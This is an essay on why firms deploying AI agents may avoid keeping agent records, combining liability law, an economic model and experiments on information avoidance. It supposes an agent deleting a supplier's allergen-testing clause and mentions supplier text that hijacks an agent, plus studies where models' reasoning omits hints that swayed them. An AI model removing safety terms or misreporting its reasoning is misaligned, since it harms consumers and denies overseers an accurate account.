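# Strategic ignorance and the incentive for AI deployers not to keep records

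## What agent records contain and how lawsuits use them

Strategic ignorance means avoiding available information because having it would bring blame, cost or a duty to act. Companies that use AI agents face a new form of this temptation. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little human involvement in each step. The company that uses the agent (the deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it) can often decide how much of the agent's activity to record. A full record helps the deployer find faults early and prove that it took care, but it can also give an injured person or a prosecutor the evidence for a case.

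Suppose a maker of packaged meals uses an agent to buy its ingredients. An AI company (the model provider) supplies the agent's language model, and another firm (the software vendor) supplies the purchasing software it runs in. At two one morning, the agent edits the contract with a spice supplier and removes the clause that requires the supplier to test every batch for peanut. It emails the supplier to confirm the change, then orders 400 kilograms of ground cumin. Five weeks later, a customer with a peanut allergy eats one of the meals, which carries no peanut warning, and ends up in intensive care.

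If a human buyer had done this, the customer's lawyer could put the buyer under oath and ask why. Nobody can do that with the agent, and there may be no account of what happened that night unless software stored one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to an old problem in economics and agency law, which is that a party acting for someone else has information the other lacks. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will close this gap when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Any chance the meal maker has of closing it depends on the agent record, meaning stored data on the agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls (its commands to other software), outputs, reasoning text, software version, permissions and human approvals.

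### Who holds what

Early work concentrated on activity logs, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) defined as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. These logs were meant to let investigators trace a harm to its source and tie the agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) added documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools it can use, because an incident can have several causes. The meal maker's standing instructions might have pushed the agent to cut costs whatever the consequences. The supplier's email might have contained text that hijacked the agent. Or the agent might have misread the testing clause as a duplicate. These explanations call for different repairs and point to different defendants, and the evidence for each is in a different part of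 the record.

| Record | In the cumin case | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's standing orders on price and quality | Deployer; software vendor if it wrote them |
| Inputs | The supplier's price list, emails and product pages that the agent read | Deployer; supplier; model provider for a limited time |
| Tool calls | The commands that edited the contract, sent the email and booked the order | Deployer's own business systems; software vendor |
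| Outputs | The email itself | Deployer; supplier |
| Reasoning text | The model's written working before each step | Model provider; deployer may get only a summary |
| Software version | Which model and which release ran that night | Model provider; software vendor; deployer if it logged them |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could change a contract without sign-off | Deployer; software vendor |
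| Human approvals | Any sign-off by the purchasing manager | Deployer |

Which records the model provider keeps depends on the product and the settings. By default OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and these may include the customer's prompts and the model's responses. It keeps data from its agent and conversation services until the customer deletes it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also keeps transcripts from the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them (*API and data retention*). If a deployer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon's rules apply instead. If the agent uses an outside company's tools, that company's retention policy covers whatever the agent sent there.

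The deployer's own logs often contain less than an outsider would expect. Many engineers follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require a log entry to include the type of operation and the name of the provider, and recommend details such as the number of words or word fragments in the input and output. The system instructions, the messages to the model, its replies and the list of available tools are recorded only if the deployer opts in. The stated reason, which is a reasonable one, is that messages are likely to contain personal data. But a meal maker that used this logging with its default settings would have evidence that its agent called a certain model several times that night, but no record of what the agent had read or written.

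### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Customers have to request it, and OpenAI requires approval. The exceptions are broad enough to matter in a lawsuit. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, and the arrangement does not cover its hosted agents. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners identify as possible child abuse material.

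Companies mostly have ordinary reasons for choosing zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists the financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research that its customers handle, along with their regulatory obligations and the trust of the people they serve. If OpenAI keeps no copy of this data, it cannot leak one. Health privacy is a weaker reason than it appears, because US health-privacy law does not require zero data retention. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for medical data that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers who use it that they do not also need zero data retention. Still, a company can have several good reasons for the setting and nothing to hide, however US prosecutors later interpret the choice.

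Providers have their own reasons to want records. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. OpenAI responded in August with a design that lets automated systems look for such patterns while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic now has an arrangement that similarly sends the safety data to the customer's own storage.

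Zero data retention limits only what the provider stores. This matters legally because a deployer can use that setting and still keep a complete log on its own servers. If neither the provider nor the meal maker has records, the provider's setting explains only why the provider has none.

### What the records can prove

A log of actions is good evidence of what happened. It would show when the agent edited the contract, what wording it removed and what quantity it ordered. A lawyer could check each entry against the supplier's mailbox and the delivery notes, and faking all of these records consistently would be hard.

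Explaining why the agent placed an order may also require a record of what it read. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added one seller-written sentence to one of the pair, such as a claim that over 100,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, six of these sentences or framings each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, and the premium needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. These two-way choices between consumer goods were much simpler than a spice contract. But if one sentence on a supplier's page can be worth a fifth of the price, a record of the order without the page the agent read may leave out the cause.

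Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lawyer looking for the cause of an agent's action would read a line such as "testing clause adds cost, remove" as a confession. Researchers can test how far such text reflects what produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with planted hints toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C, or that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused the switch in those runs, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning would mention it.

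A separate AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when it cited the model's own earlier answer. These figures are uncertain. A second method of scoring the same cases gave 82.6%, and earlier researchers who used less explicit hints had found a rate of only 39% for one of the models, against 74.8% in Young's test. None of these results supports treating a factor's absence from the reasoning text as proof that it played no part.

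In Young's rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A deployer that saves only the answers therefore keeps the less revealing part. It may have little choice, because OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states that customers do not get the raw reasoning. They can ask for a summary, and under zero data retention they can receive encrypted reasoning to send back with the next request. The meal maker could then be storing the agent's reasoning without being able to read it.

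A trace that restates the right rule is also weak evidence that the agent followed it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested agents in a poker simulator where every decision had a checkable reference answer. In about a third of the errors Wang could interpret from Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the agent estimated the inputs correctly and restated the rule, then reached a conclusion that contradicted it. The purchasing agent could likewise note that safety clauses must stay and then remove them.

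Rerunning the agent with one input changed is a better way to find the cause. Young could identify a hint's influence because each question was also run without the hint, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies statistical tests to hiring, loan and university admission decisions to find influences that the model's reasoning does not mention. The meal maker could similarly remove one sentence from the supplier's page, run the agent again on otherwise identical material, and see whether the testing clause remains. It would need several runs of each version, because the same model can answer differently each time. The experiment works only if someone kept the inputs, the settings and the software version, and the provider still offers that model.

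### Four ways of not knowing

The simplest way for the meal maker not to know is to keep no agent records. This may happen without a decision if nobody changes a default setting. The contract system would still show that the clause was gone, but no one could recover what the agent read beforehand.

Deleting a record differs from never making one because the record existed until a person or a timer destroyed it. Automatic deletion can be innocent. The customer fell ill 35 days after the agent's night of work, so a log with a 30-day limit had been deleted five days before anyone had a reason to save it. But deletion tends to leave evidence of its own, in the form of a policy, a schedule and a date, and a judge can ask who set them and when.

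The easiest way to stay ignorant is to store records and not read them. Storing logs takes little work but reading them takes a lot, so a busy purchasing department might go months without opening its agent's logs. This is dangerous for the deployer, which gets no benefit from the information while the customer's lawyer can still obtain all of it, including any record that the agent dropped testing clauses twice in the spring.

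The last way is to have someone else hold the record. The agent might run entirely on the software vendor's servers, so that the meal maker can truthfully say it has no transcript. Getting the transcript then depends largely on whether the contract lets the meal maker fetch it, how long the vendor keeps it, and whether anybody remembers to ask in time. Companies outsource software for many reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so it is hard to infer the motive from the arrangement alone.

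### The legal terms

A customer who sues needs evidence that is mostly on other people's computers. In the United States, the main way to get it is discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents and data before trial when the other side requests them. This covers material in a party's possession, custody or control, so a transcript on the vendor's servers usually counts if the meal maker has a legal right to obtain it. Courts in most EU countries order disclosure more narrowly. Discovery generally covers only records that already exist, so a judge can't order the meal maker to produce a log of a night that nobody recorded.

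The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too weak to decide a case. In a civil case, the person suing normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. So unless another rule shifts the loss, a missing record first hurts the customer who sues. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

What the customer must prove depends on the kind of liability. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. The customer would argue that no reasonable food company lets software strike out a safety clause without a human check, and would want records of the permissions, the approvals and any earlier trouble. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble other products and that the law of civil wrongs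 needs refinements rather than replacement, though some scholars think AI is too unpredictable for rules like negligence.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. US states commonly apply it to companies that sell defective products, and EU law applies it to producers of such products. A meal with undeclared peanut would probably count as defective. The agent record then matters much less to whether the meal maker owes the customer compensation, because the defect is in the meal itself. It still matters to whether the meal maker can recover the money from the supplier or the vendor. Most mistakes a purchasing agent could make, such as ordering twice or sending one supplier's prices to another, involve no defective product, so fault or contract terms will usually decide those cases.

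The law distinguishes actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge means that the person knew, as when a purchasing manager has read an alert. Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who should have known, whether or not they did. An unread log of two earlier incidents is typical evidence of constructive knowledge, since a court may decide that a careful manager would have read it.

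The distinction can greatly affect how much a defendant pays, because US courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. Ordinary carelessness does not normally justify them. Courts usually require something closer to malice or conscious disregard of a known danger, and many states demand stronger proof of this than of the rest of the case. Constructive knowledge will often not meet that standard. If the log shows that the purchasing manager opened both spring alerts and left the agent's permissions unchanged, the customer's lawyer has a plausible case for punitive damages.

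## When liability makes ignorance cheaper: the economic model

A deployer decides how much to record before it knows whether anything will go wrong. It can weigh the accidents that records would prevent against the cost of keeping them and the lawsuits they would help plaintiffs win. A company that considers only its own costs may prefer to keep no agent records, even when they would save society far more than they cost.

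Take a mistake that involves no defective product, so that the injured person has to prove negligence. The meal maker's agent also books deliveries, and one night it enters a pallet of industrial cleaning fluid as ordinary freight. The containers leak, and the fumes permanently damage the truck driver's lungs. Six quantities describe the meal maker's position before that night:

- q0 is the yearly chance of such an incident if the deployer keeps no agent records.
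- q1 is the yearly chance if it keeps them.
- s0 is the chance that the victim proves the case without records.
- s1 is the chance that the victim proves the case with records.
- H is the damages, which the model sets equal to the harm.
- c is the yearly cost of storing and reading the records.

Records lower the chance of an incident only if somebody uses them, for instance by noticing that the agent has twice chosen the wrong freight category. The chance of proof covers every step from injury to payment, so a driver who never sues, or never learns that software made the booking, counts as one who fails to prove the case. If the two sides settle, s is roughly the fraction of H that the deployer agrees to pay.

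The deployer expects to pay q0·s0·H a year without records and q1·s1·H + c with them. It therefore keeps records if

q1·s1·H + c < q0·s0·H

Society's calculation leaves out s, because somebody bears the harm whether or not the driver wins. Society gains from records if

q1·H + c < q0·H

Suppose, for illustration, that q0 is 1%, q1 is 0.6%, s0 is 0.2, s1 is 0.6, H is $10 million and c is $5,000. Without records, the deployer expects to pay 1% × 0.2 × $10 million, or $20,000 a year. With records, it expects to pay 0.6% × 0.6 × $10 million, or $36,000, plus $5,000 for the records, for a total of $41,000. But keeping records lowers the social cost from $100,000 to $65,000.

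Keeping no records saves the deployer $21,000 a year and adds $56,000 to victims' uncompensated losses. Without records, victims suffer $100,000 of harm in an average year and recover $20,000, which leaves $80,000 uncompensated. With records, they would suffer $60,000 and recover $36,000, which would leave $24,000 uncompensated.

Even if storage were free, the deployer would still choose not to keep records, because it would expect to pay $36,000 with them and $20,000 without them. Higher damages would strengthen that incentive. If H were $20 million, the deployer would pay $40,000 without records and $77,000 with them, because records make it more likely to lose in court. With the other figures unchanged, records would have to cut the yearly chance of an incident to below 0.25%, preventing more than three incidents in four, before keeping them saved the deployer money. Society would gain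 if they cut it to anything below 0.95%.

Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that liability gives weaker incentives to the degree that injurers might escape suit. A deployer that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm it causes will buy any precaution, including records, only if it costs less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent. Records have the further drawback of raising the fraction the deployer expects to pay. A setting in the booking software that stops the agent from changing a freight category would not raise it, because the setting stores nothing. If it also costs $5,000 and prevents the same four incidents in ten, it saves the deployer $8,000 in expected damages, so the deployer buys it. A company reasoning this way would spend its safety budget on controls that leave no evidence.

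### When records pay for themselves

The deployer's decision changes at two break-even points. If s1 stays at 0.6, the deployer keeps records once s0 reaches 0.41, because 1% × 0.41 × $10 million equals the $41,000 that records would cost it. Victims might raise s0 that far with evidence held by others, such as the haulier's booking system or the supplier's emails. An adverse inference, which lets a court assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, would also raise s0.

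If s0 stays at 0.2, the deployer keeps records as long as s1 is below 0.25, which can happen when records tend to clear the deployer. The log might show that the agent had correct instructions, that a manager checked the booking, and that the supplier's data sheet described the fluid as harmless. If records always revealed the truth, s1 would be the share of incidents in which the deployer was at fault. A company that expected to be at fault in fewer than a quarter of its incidents would keep records and a more careless one would not, so evidence would be missing where victims most need it.

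Companies may also keep records because they fear wrongful verdicts. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005) explains that when courts make mistakes in judging care, injurers tend to take more than the required amount to protect themselves against a wrong finding. Good documentation can offer the same protection, but the deployer has to be fairly sure what its records will contain. Jurors may also hold it against a company that it analysed a risk at all.

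An accident could also cost the meal maker customers, staff time and its haulage contract, whether or not the driver wins damages. Because records prevent 0.4 incidents per hundred years of operation, these losses would have to reach $5.25 million per incident to cancel the $21,000 advantage of ignorance. That is a large loss for one leaking pallet, but a company whose brand depends on safety could easily lose that much.

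### Strict liability and punitive damages

Shavell notes in the 2005 survey that a court has to observe only the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the injurer took. The victim still has to prove who caused the harm.

If the law made deployers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, and the haulier's system showed the agent choosing the wrong category, the driver could prove the case with or without the deployer's records, so s0 and s1 would both be 1. The deployer's costs would then equal the social costs, $100,000 without records and $65,000 with them, so it would keep the records.

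Now suppose that the haulier's system stores only the final booking, and that the supplier could also have edited that booking. The agent record may then be the only proof of who made the mistake. If s0 is 0.2 and s1 is 1, the deployer pays $20,000 without records and $65,000 with them. Strict liability then makes ignorance more attractive than the negligence rule did, because records turn a weak claim into a certain one. Strict liability would work on these figures only if victims could prove causation without the deployer's records at least 65% of the time.

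| Case | s0 | s1 | Deployer pays without records | Deployer pays with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.2 | 0.6 | $20,000 | $41,000 |
| Negligence, records tend to exonerate | 0.2 | 0.2 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Strict liability, causation provable either way | 1 | 1 | $100,000 | $65,000 |
| Strict liability, only records prove causation | 0.2 | 1 | $20,000 | $65,000 |

The social cost is $100,000 without records and $65,000 with them in every row.

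Punitive damages add a term that depends on knowledge. Let P be the punitive award, and let k0 and k1 be the chance that the victim proves the deployer knew of the danger, without and with records. The deployer now keeps records if

q1·(s1·H + k1·P) + c < q0·(s0·H + k0·P)

If P is $20 million, k0 is 1% and k1 is 5%, the deployer pays $22,000 without records and $47,000 with them, so the advantage of ignorance grows from $21,000 to $25,000. The increase is small because proof of actual knowledge is rare, and it would be much larger for a company that had already seen warnings and expected to see more. But if courts treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge often enough to raise k0 to about 14%, the deployer would do better with records.

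### What earlier models assumed about proof

Economists have studied the incentive to learn about risk for more than thirty years, and their early results were fairly reassuring. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered an injurer who does not know how dangerous an activity is and can pay to find out before choosing how much care to take. Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, and so keeps all the savings from better information. The injurer therefore gathers the right amount of information and takes the right amount of care.

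Under negligence, the result depends on what the court compares the injurer's conduct with. The labels below follow the summary of Shavell's findings in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014).

| Negligence rule | What the court asks | Incentive to gather information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Did the injurer gather the information? If not, it is negligent however careful it was. | Right |
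| Conditional | Did it take the care that suits someone who gathers information whenever that is worthwhile? | Right |
| Unconditional | Did it take the care that suits someone fully informed, whether or not the information was worth its cost? | Too strong |
| Actual information | Did it take the care that suits what it really knew? | Too weak |

The unconditional rule gives too strong an incentive because an injurer who learns the risk and takes proper care owes nothing, even if an accident happens anyway. Escaping liability in this way benefits the injurer but not society. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, analysed this rule and found the same pattern for advice about how much liability an act would properly bring. Demand for that advice is right under strict liability and excessive under negligence. They also found that demand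 for advice about courts' likely mistakes is excessive under both rules. A lawyer who recommends keeping fewer logs because victims will then struggle to prove their cases is giving much the same kind of advice, since it cuts the client's payments without preventing any harm.

Only the actual-information rule rewards strategic ignorance. Suppose a company must spend $30,000 on care if it knows its cargo is dangerous, nothing if it knows the cargo is safe, and $10,000 if it does not know. If the two kinds of cargo are equally likely, finding out raises the company's average spending on care from $10,000 to $15,000, while the benefit of the extra care goes to drivers. Finding out would save the company money if uninformed companies had to spend more than $15,000, so whether ignorance is cheaper depends on how quickly the required care rises with the danger.

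Real negligence law is mostly closer to the complete and conditional rules, because constructive knowledge is enough to find a defendant careless. Punitive damages, which usually depend on actual knowledge, are closer to the actual-information rule. In theory, then, ordinary negligence law would give deployers enough reason to learn what their agents do, and only punitive damages would discourage them from learning it.

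The reassuring results depend on Bajtelsmit and Thistle's explicit assumption that courts work perfectly, so that after an accident everyone can verify how much care the injurer took. In these models, information changes what the injurer knows but not what the victim can prove. An agent record changes both, because it is often the only way to verify what care the deployer took, and the deployer decides whether it exists. Setting s0 and s1 equal to 1 whenever the deployer is at fault would restore those results, but the deployer's choice of whether to keep a record makes the two values differ.

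A court could still apply the complete rule to a company with no logs, since their absence is easy to prove. Even if the driver proves it and persuades the court that a careful company would have kept logs, the driver must also show that the failure to keep them caused the injury. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%, and Shavell notes in a survey that an injurer who expects to stay below that threshold has no motive to reduce the risk. Here records would have prevented four incidents in ten, so without other evidence the probability that their absence caused the injury is 40%, and the driver loses.

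Some courts have instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Under that rule, the deployer would pay $4 million in the 80% of cases where the driver could not prove any other carelessness and $10 million in the rest. That comes to $52,000 a year without records, compared with $41,000 with them.

Unread logs are harder to deal with, because a court can't easily tell whether anyone at the meal maker looked at them regularly. Shavell gives the similar example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and explains that a court can't include in its standard of care something it can't observe. Strict liability would still encourage regular checking, provided victims could prove causation.

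### Insurance

Most companies insure against lawsuits, and this weakens the incentive to learn about risk even when proof is not a problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that information is free, that injurers dislike uncertainty, and that insurers compete until premiums just cover expected claims. An injurer that does not know whether its activity is safe or dangerous can buy cover at an average price. One that finds out may face much higher or lower costs, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call "classification risk".

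Suppose a small haulage firm would spend $52,000 a year on care and insurance if it did not know how dangerous its cargo was. If it found out, it would spend either $10,000 or $90,000, with equal probability. Finding out would save it $2,000 on average, because it could match its precautions to the danger. But the firm would also face an even chance of a $90,000 bill, and many small firms would pay more than $2,000 to avoid that risk, so for them even free information has a negative value.

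Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that under strict liability, information is always worth having without insurance but can have negative value once insurance is available. The same holds under the complete and unconditional negligence rules. Under the conditional rule, information never has negative value, because the standard of care takes account of whether it is worth having. Under strict liability, an insurer could also solve the problem by charging everyone the same premium and paying a rebate to those who discover that their activity is dangerous and take the extra care it requires.

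Classification risk matters less to a large company, which can absorb an unexpected $90,000. The effect of insurance on the incentive to keep proof is likely to matter more. In the first example, expected claims are $36,000 a year for a deployer with records and $20,000 for one without. An insurer that looked only at claims would charge the deployer with records more, even though its agent injured fewer people. If the insurer ignored records, the deployer would pay the same premium either way and could save $5,000 by not keeping any. Insurers would have a commercial reason to demand agent records only if the records reduced payouts, by defeating enough claims or preventing enough accidents. Even insured deployers bear some of the cost, because premiums rise after claims and some US jurisdictions do not let companies insure against punitive damages.

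### Monitoring and the firm's own liability

Legal scholars found the same problem when they studied crime inside companies. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, even if it had forbidden them. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed why this form of strict liability may discourage companies from monitoring their staff. Monitoring deters employees because they are more likely to get caught, but it also makes the government more likely to discover the crimes that still happen and punish the company for them. If the second effect is larger, a company reduces its expected penalties by monitoring less.

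In the model, the deterrent effect of monitoring lowers q and the detection effect raises s. A penalty that applies equally to deployers with and without records can't solve the problem, however large it is. With the figures above, a deployer with records has a 0.36% chance of paying each year and one without records has a 0.2% chance, so the expected fine is always lower without records.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less profitable, from policing measures, which raise the chance that wrongdoers face punishment. The setting that locks the agent's freight categories is a preventive measure. Agent records are mostly a policing measure, although they also help engineers prevent future mistakes. Strict liability encourages prevention but can discourage policing.

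One alternative is to make a company liable only if it failed in a duty to prevent, detect or report wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman object that a company that meets this duty doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it does too much of the harmful activity. The meal maker already has a similar incentive. If its agent's accidents cost it only $20,000 a year, it will use the agent to save $30,000 in staff time, even though the accidents cost society at least $65,000.

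Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a composite regime. Every company remains liable, but one that carries out its policing duties pays a lower penalty. The lower penalty should still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the company bears the full expected cost of what it does. If the chance of proof with records is 0.6, a deployer that keeps them would face a penalty of $10 million divided by 0.6, or about $16.7 million, and its total yearly cost would be $65,000. The penalty for a deployer without records would have to exceed $32.5 million for ignorance to cost more than keeping records.

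The discount has to be large. If the full penalty is $10 million, a deployer needs a reduction of more than 58% to be better off with records. A larger full penalty lowers the necessary discount, but never below about 44%, because records make payment 1.8 times as likely. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that US federal sentencing rules for companies offer discounts that are too small. The rules reduce fines for companies that run effective compliance programmes, report crimes or cooperate with investigators, but they offer the smallest percentage reductions to large companies whose managers were involved.

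Arlen cites evidence that crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the rules came in as before. This fits the argument, although it could have other causes. Since 1999, the US Department of Justice has gone further by encouraging prosecutors not to prosecute companies that police themselves. A private lawsuit normally offers nothing comparable, since compensation depends on the driver's losses and the judge does not reduce it because the meal maker kept good logs.

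Employees who know that the company reads their email have a reason to behave, which Arlen counts as a benefit of monitoring. An AI purchasing agent has no job to lose, so it lacks this reason. Recording its activity may deter the people who set it up or approve its actions, but most of the safety benefit has to come from someone reading the records and correcting the agent. If the company stops doing this, it loses most of the benefit, but the records can still be used against it in court.

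### Liability for AI advice

So far the deployer has been the only defendant. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines whether the company that uses an AI system or the one that develops it should pay when the system gives false advice. In the model, a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, chooses between a safe option and a profitable one that may harm other people. An AI system recommends an option, and the professional can pay to check the recommendation, although the check sometimes misses an error. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but its customers can't see how much it spends.

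If the professional is liable, it checks the system's advice exactly when checking is worthwhile for society, because it receives the profit and pays for the harm. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system, since it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional can shift the blame to the developer. A professional with little reputation at stake then follows every favourable recommendation without checking.

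Professionals with much reputation to lose may check advice on projects they should have turned down outright, or turn down worthwhile projects because they know they will have too little reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability should fall on the user only where getting people to check is critical, and that it may be better to move it to the developer as the technology improves. They also find that better AI can do harm if it leads people to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

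The case for making the user liable assumes that the user pays for every harm. If victims can prove only a fifth of their cases, the user weighs the cost of checking against a fifth of the harm and checks too rarely. Liability therefore gives the user less reason to supervise the agent if the user can choose to keep no records.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that shifts liability to the developer if the user checked the AI's advice. Fewer situations would then call for the user to bear all the liability, but a court would have to be able to verify the check. A deployer hoping to benefit from this rule would want a dated log of what its staff reviewed and approved. It would have much less reason to keep the rest of the agent record, which might show that the review was careless.

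## Evidence that people and companies avoid knowledge

The economic model shows when a deployer would save money by not knowing what its agents do. It doesn't show whether deployers avoid knowledge in practice, because a company might never do that calculation, and the employees who choose the logging settings seldom pay the damages. Experiments show fairly well whether individuals avoid knowledge. The evidence about companies comes mostly from verdicts, investigations and whistleblowers, and is harder to interpret.

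### Choosing not to look

The standard experiment is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant chooses between two options that also determine what an anonymous partner earns. Option A pays the chooser $6 and option B pays $5. In the open version, the chooser sees that A pays the partner $1 and B pays the partner $5. In the hidden version, a coin flip has decided whether the partner's payoffs are these or the reverse, in which case A is better for both people. The chooser can find out which applies for free by clicking a button.

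When people could see the payoffs, 74% gave up the dollar, compared with 37% when the same payoffs were hidden until they clicked. About half never clicked, and everyone who faced the conflicting payoffs without looking took the $6. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, suspected that some people did not look because they didn't want to make the effort of clicking. They gave each chooser two folders, one that revealed the partner's payoffs and one that did not, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged payments so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share who chose generously fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made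 choices, so these percentages are rough.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. It found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. This drop is smaller than the 37 points in the original experiment.

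These results don't explain why people don't look. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the experiment with 4,626 people and added a version in which the chooser's payoff went to a third participant. Choosers in that version could not gain from ignorance, but many still did not look. By comparing the two versions, Exley and Kessler estimated that a wish to protect one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between other people's interests.

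If companies behave like the people in these experiments, many agent records would be missing even if no court could use them. Default settings, such as OpenTelemetry's, would then matter a great deal. Exley and Kessler cite work by Grossman (2014) in which avoidance fell substantially when people had to choose between knowing and not knowing. A setup screen that made deployers choose whether to keep records might have a similar effect. However, people also had to choose in Larson and Capra's folder experiment, and half still chose ignorance.

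### Explanations of an AI's prediction

The experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) was closer to what a deployer does. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real $10,000 loans to unemployed borrowers. An AI model had rated one borrower low risk and another high risk. Participants could look at the ratings and then, separately, at an explanation of how the model had reached them. Some participants earned a fixed 50-cent bonus, while the others earned a dollar only if the borrower repaid.

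*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study in which about 80% of participants looked at an AI model's ratings of borrowers and about 45% looked at the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment looked at the ratings more often than the others did, but they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper. Some explanations revealed that the model had counted race and gender against a borrower, and participants who learned this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, against the model's advice. Participants paid for repayment therefore had a financial reason to skip the explanation, since going against the model's advice could reduce their bonus.

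In a further comparison, Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details (in the experiment's 2025 registration, whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even). The gap between the two pay schemes then almost vanished. People paid for repayment were willing to read explanations that could not embarrass them, which makes their motive for avoiding the others clearer.

But over half of all participants skipped the explanation, and the repayment bonus accounts for only a small part of that. Chan's second experiment suggests that people also misjudge what an explanation is worth. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. They were then told that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be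 unreliable, but the price people offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan first walked them through this reasoning. Similarly, a purchasing manager who hears that a supplier has rewritten its product page may not realise that this is a new reason to read the agent's log.

Chan also tested how outsiders react. Participants could pay a little to cut the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. On average they cut earnings by 13.3%, and the penalty was 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. Jurors who felt the same way would punish a deployer for deliberately switching off its logs, if the victim could prove that the deployer had done so.

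### How jurors treat a company that looked

Jurors may also punish a company for having studied a risk. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, attributes the size of the award partly to GM's own study of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Another jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash and a six-year-old boy died. Chrysler had considered a new latch part, which would have cost $100,000 in tooling plus 50 cents a vehicle, and had decided that the defect posed no significant risk. An appeals court later threw out the punitive award.

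Viscusi thinks jurors compared the 50-cent cost of the part with the death of one child, when they should have compared the cost of fitting it to every vehicle with the number of deaths it would prevent. This is plausible, but the Chrysler case only weakly supports it. Fitting the part to a million vans would have cost $600,000, which is worth spending to save even one life, so the jury may have punished Chrysler for making a bad decision rather than for analysing the costs and benefits.

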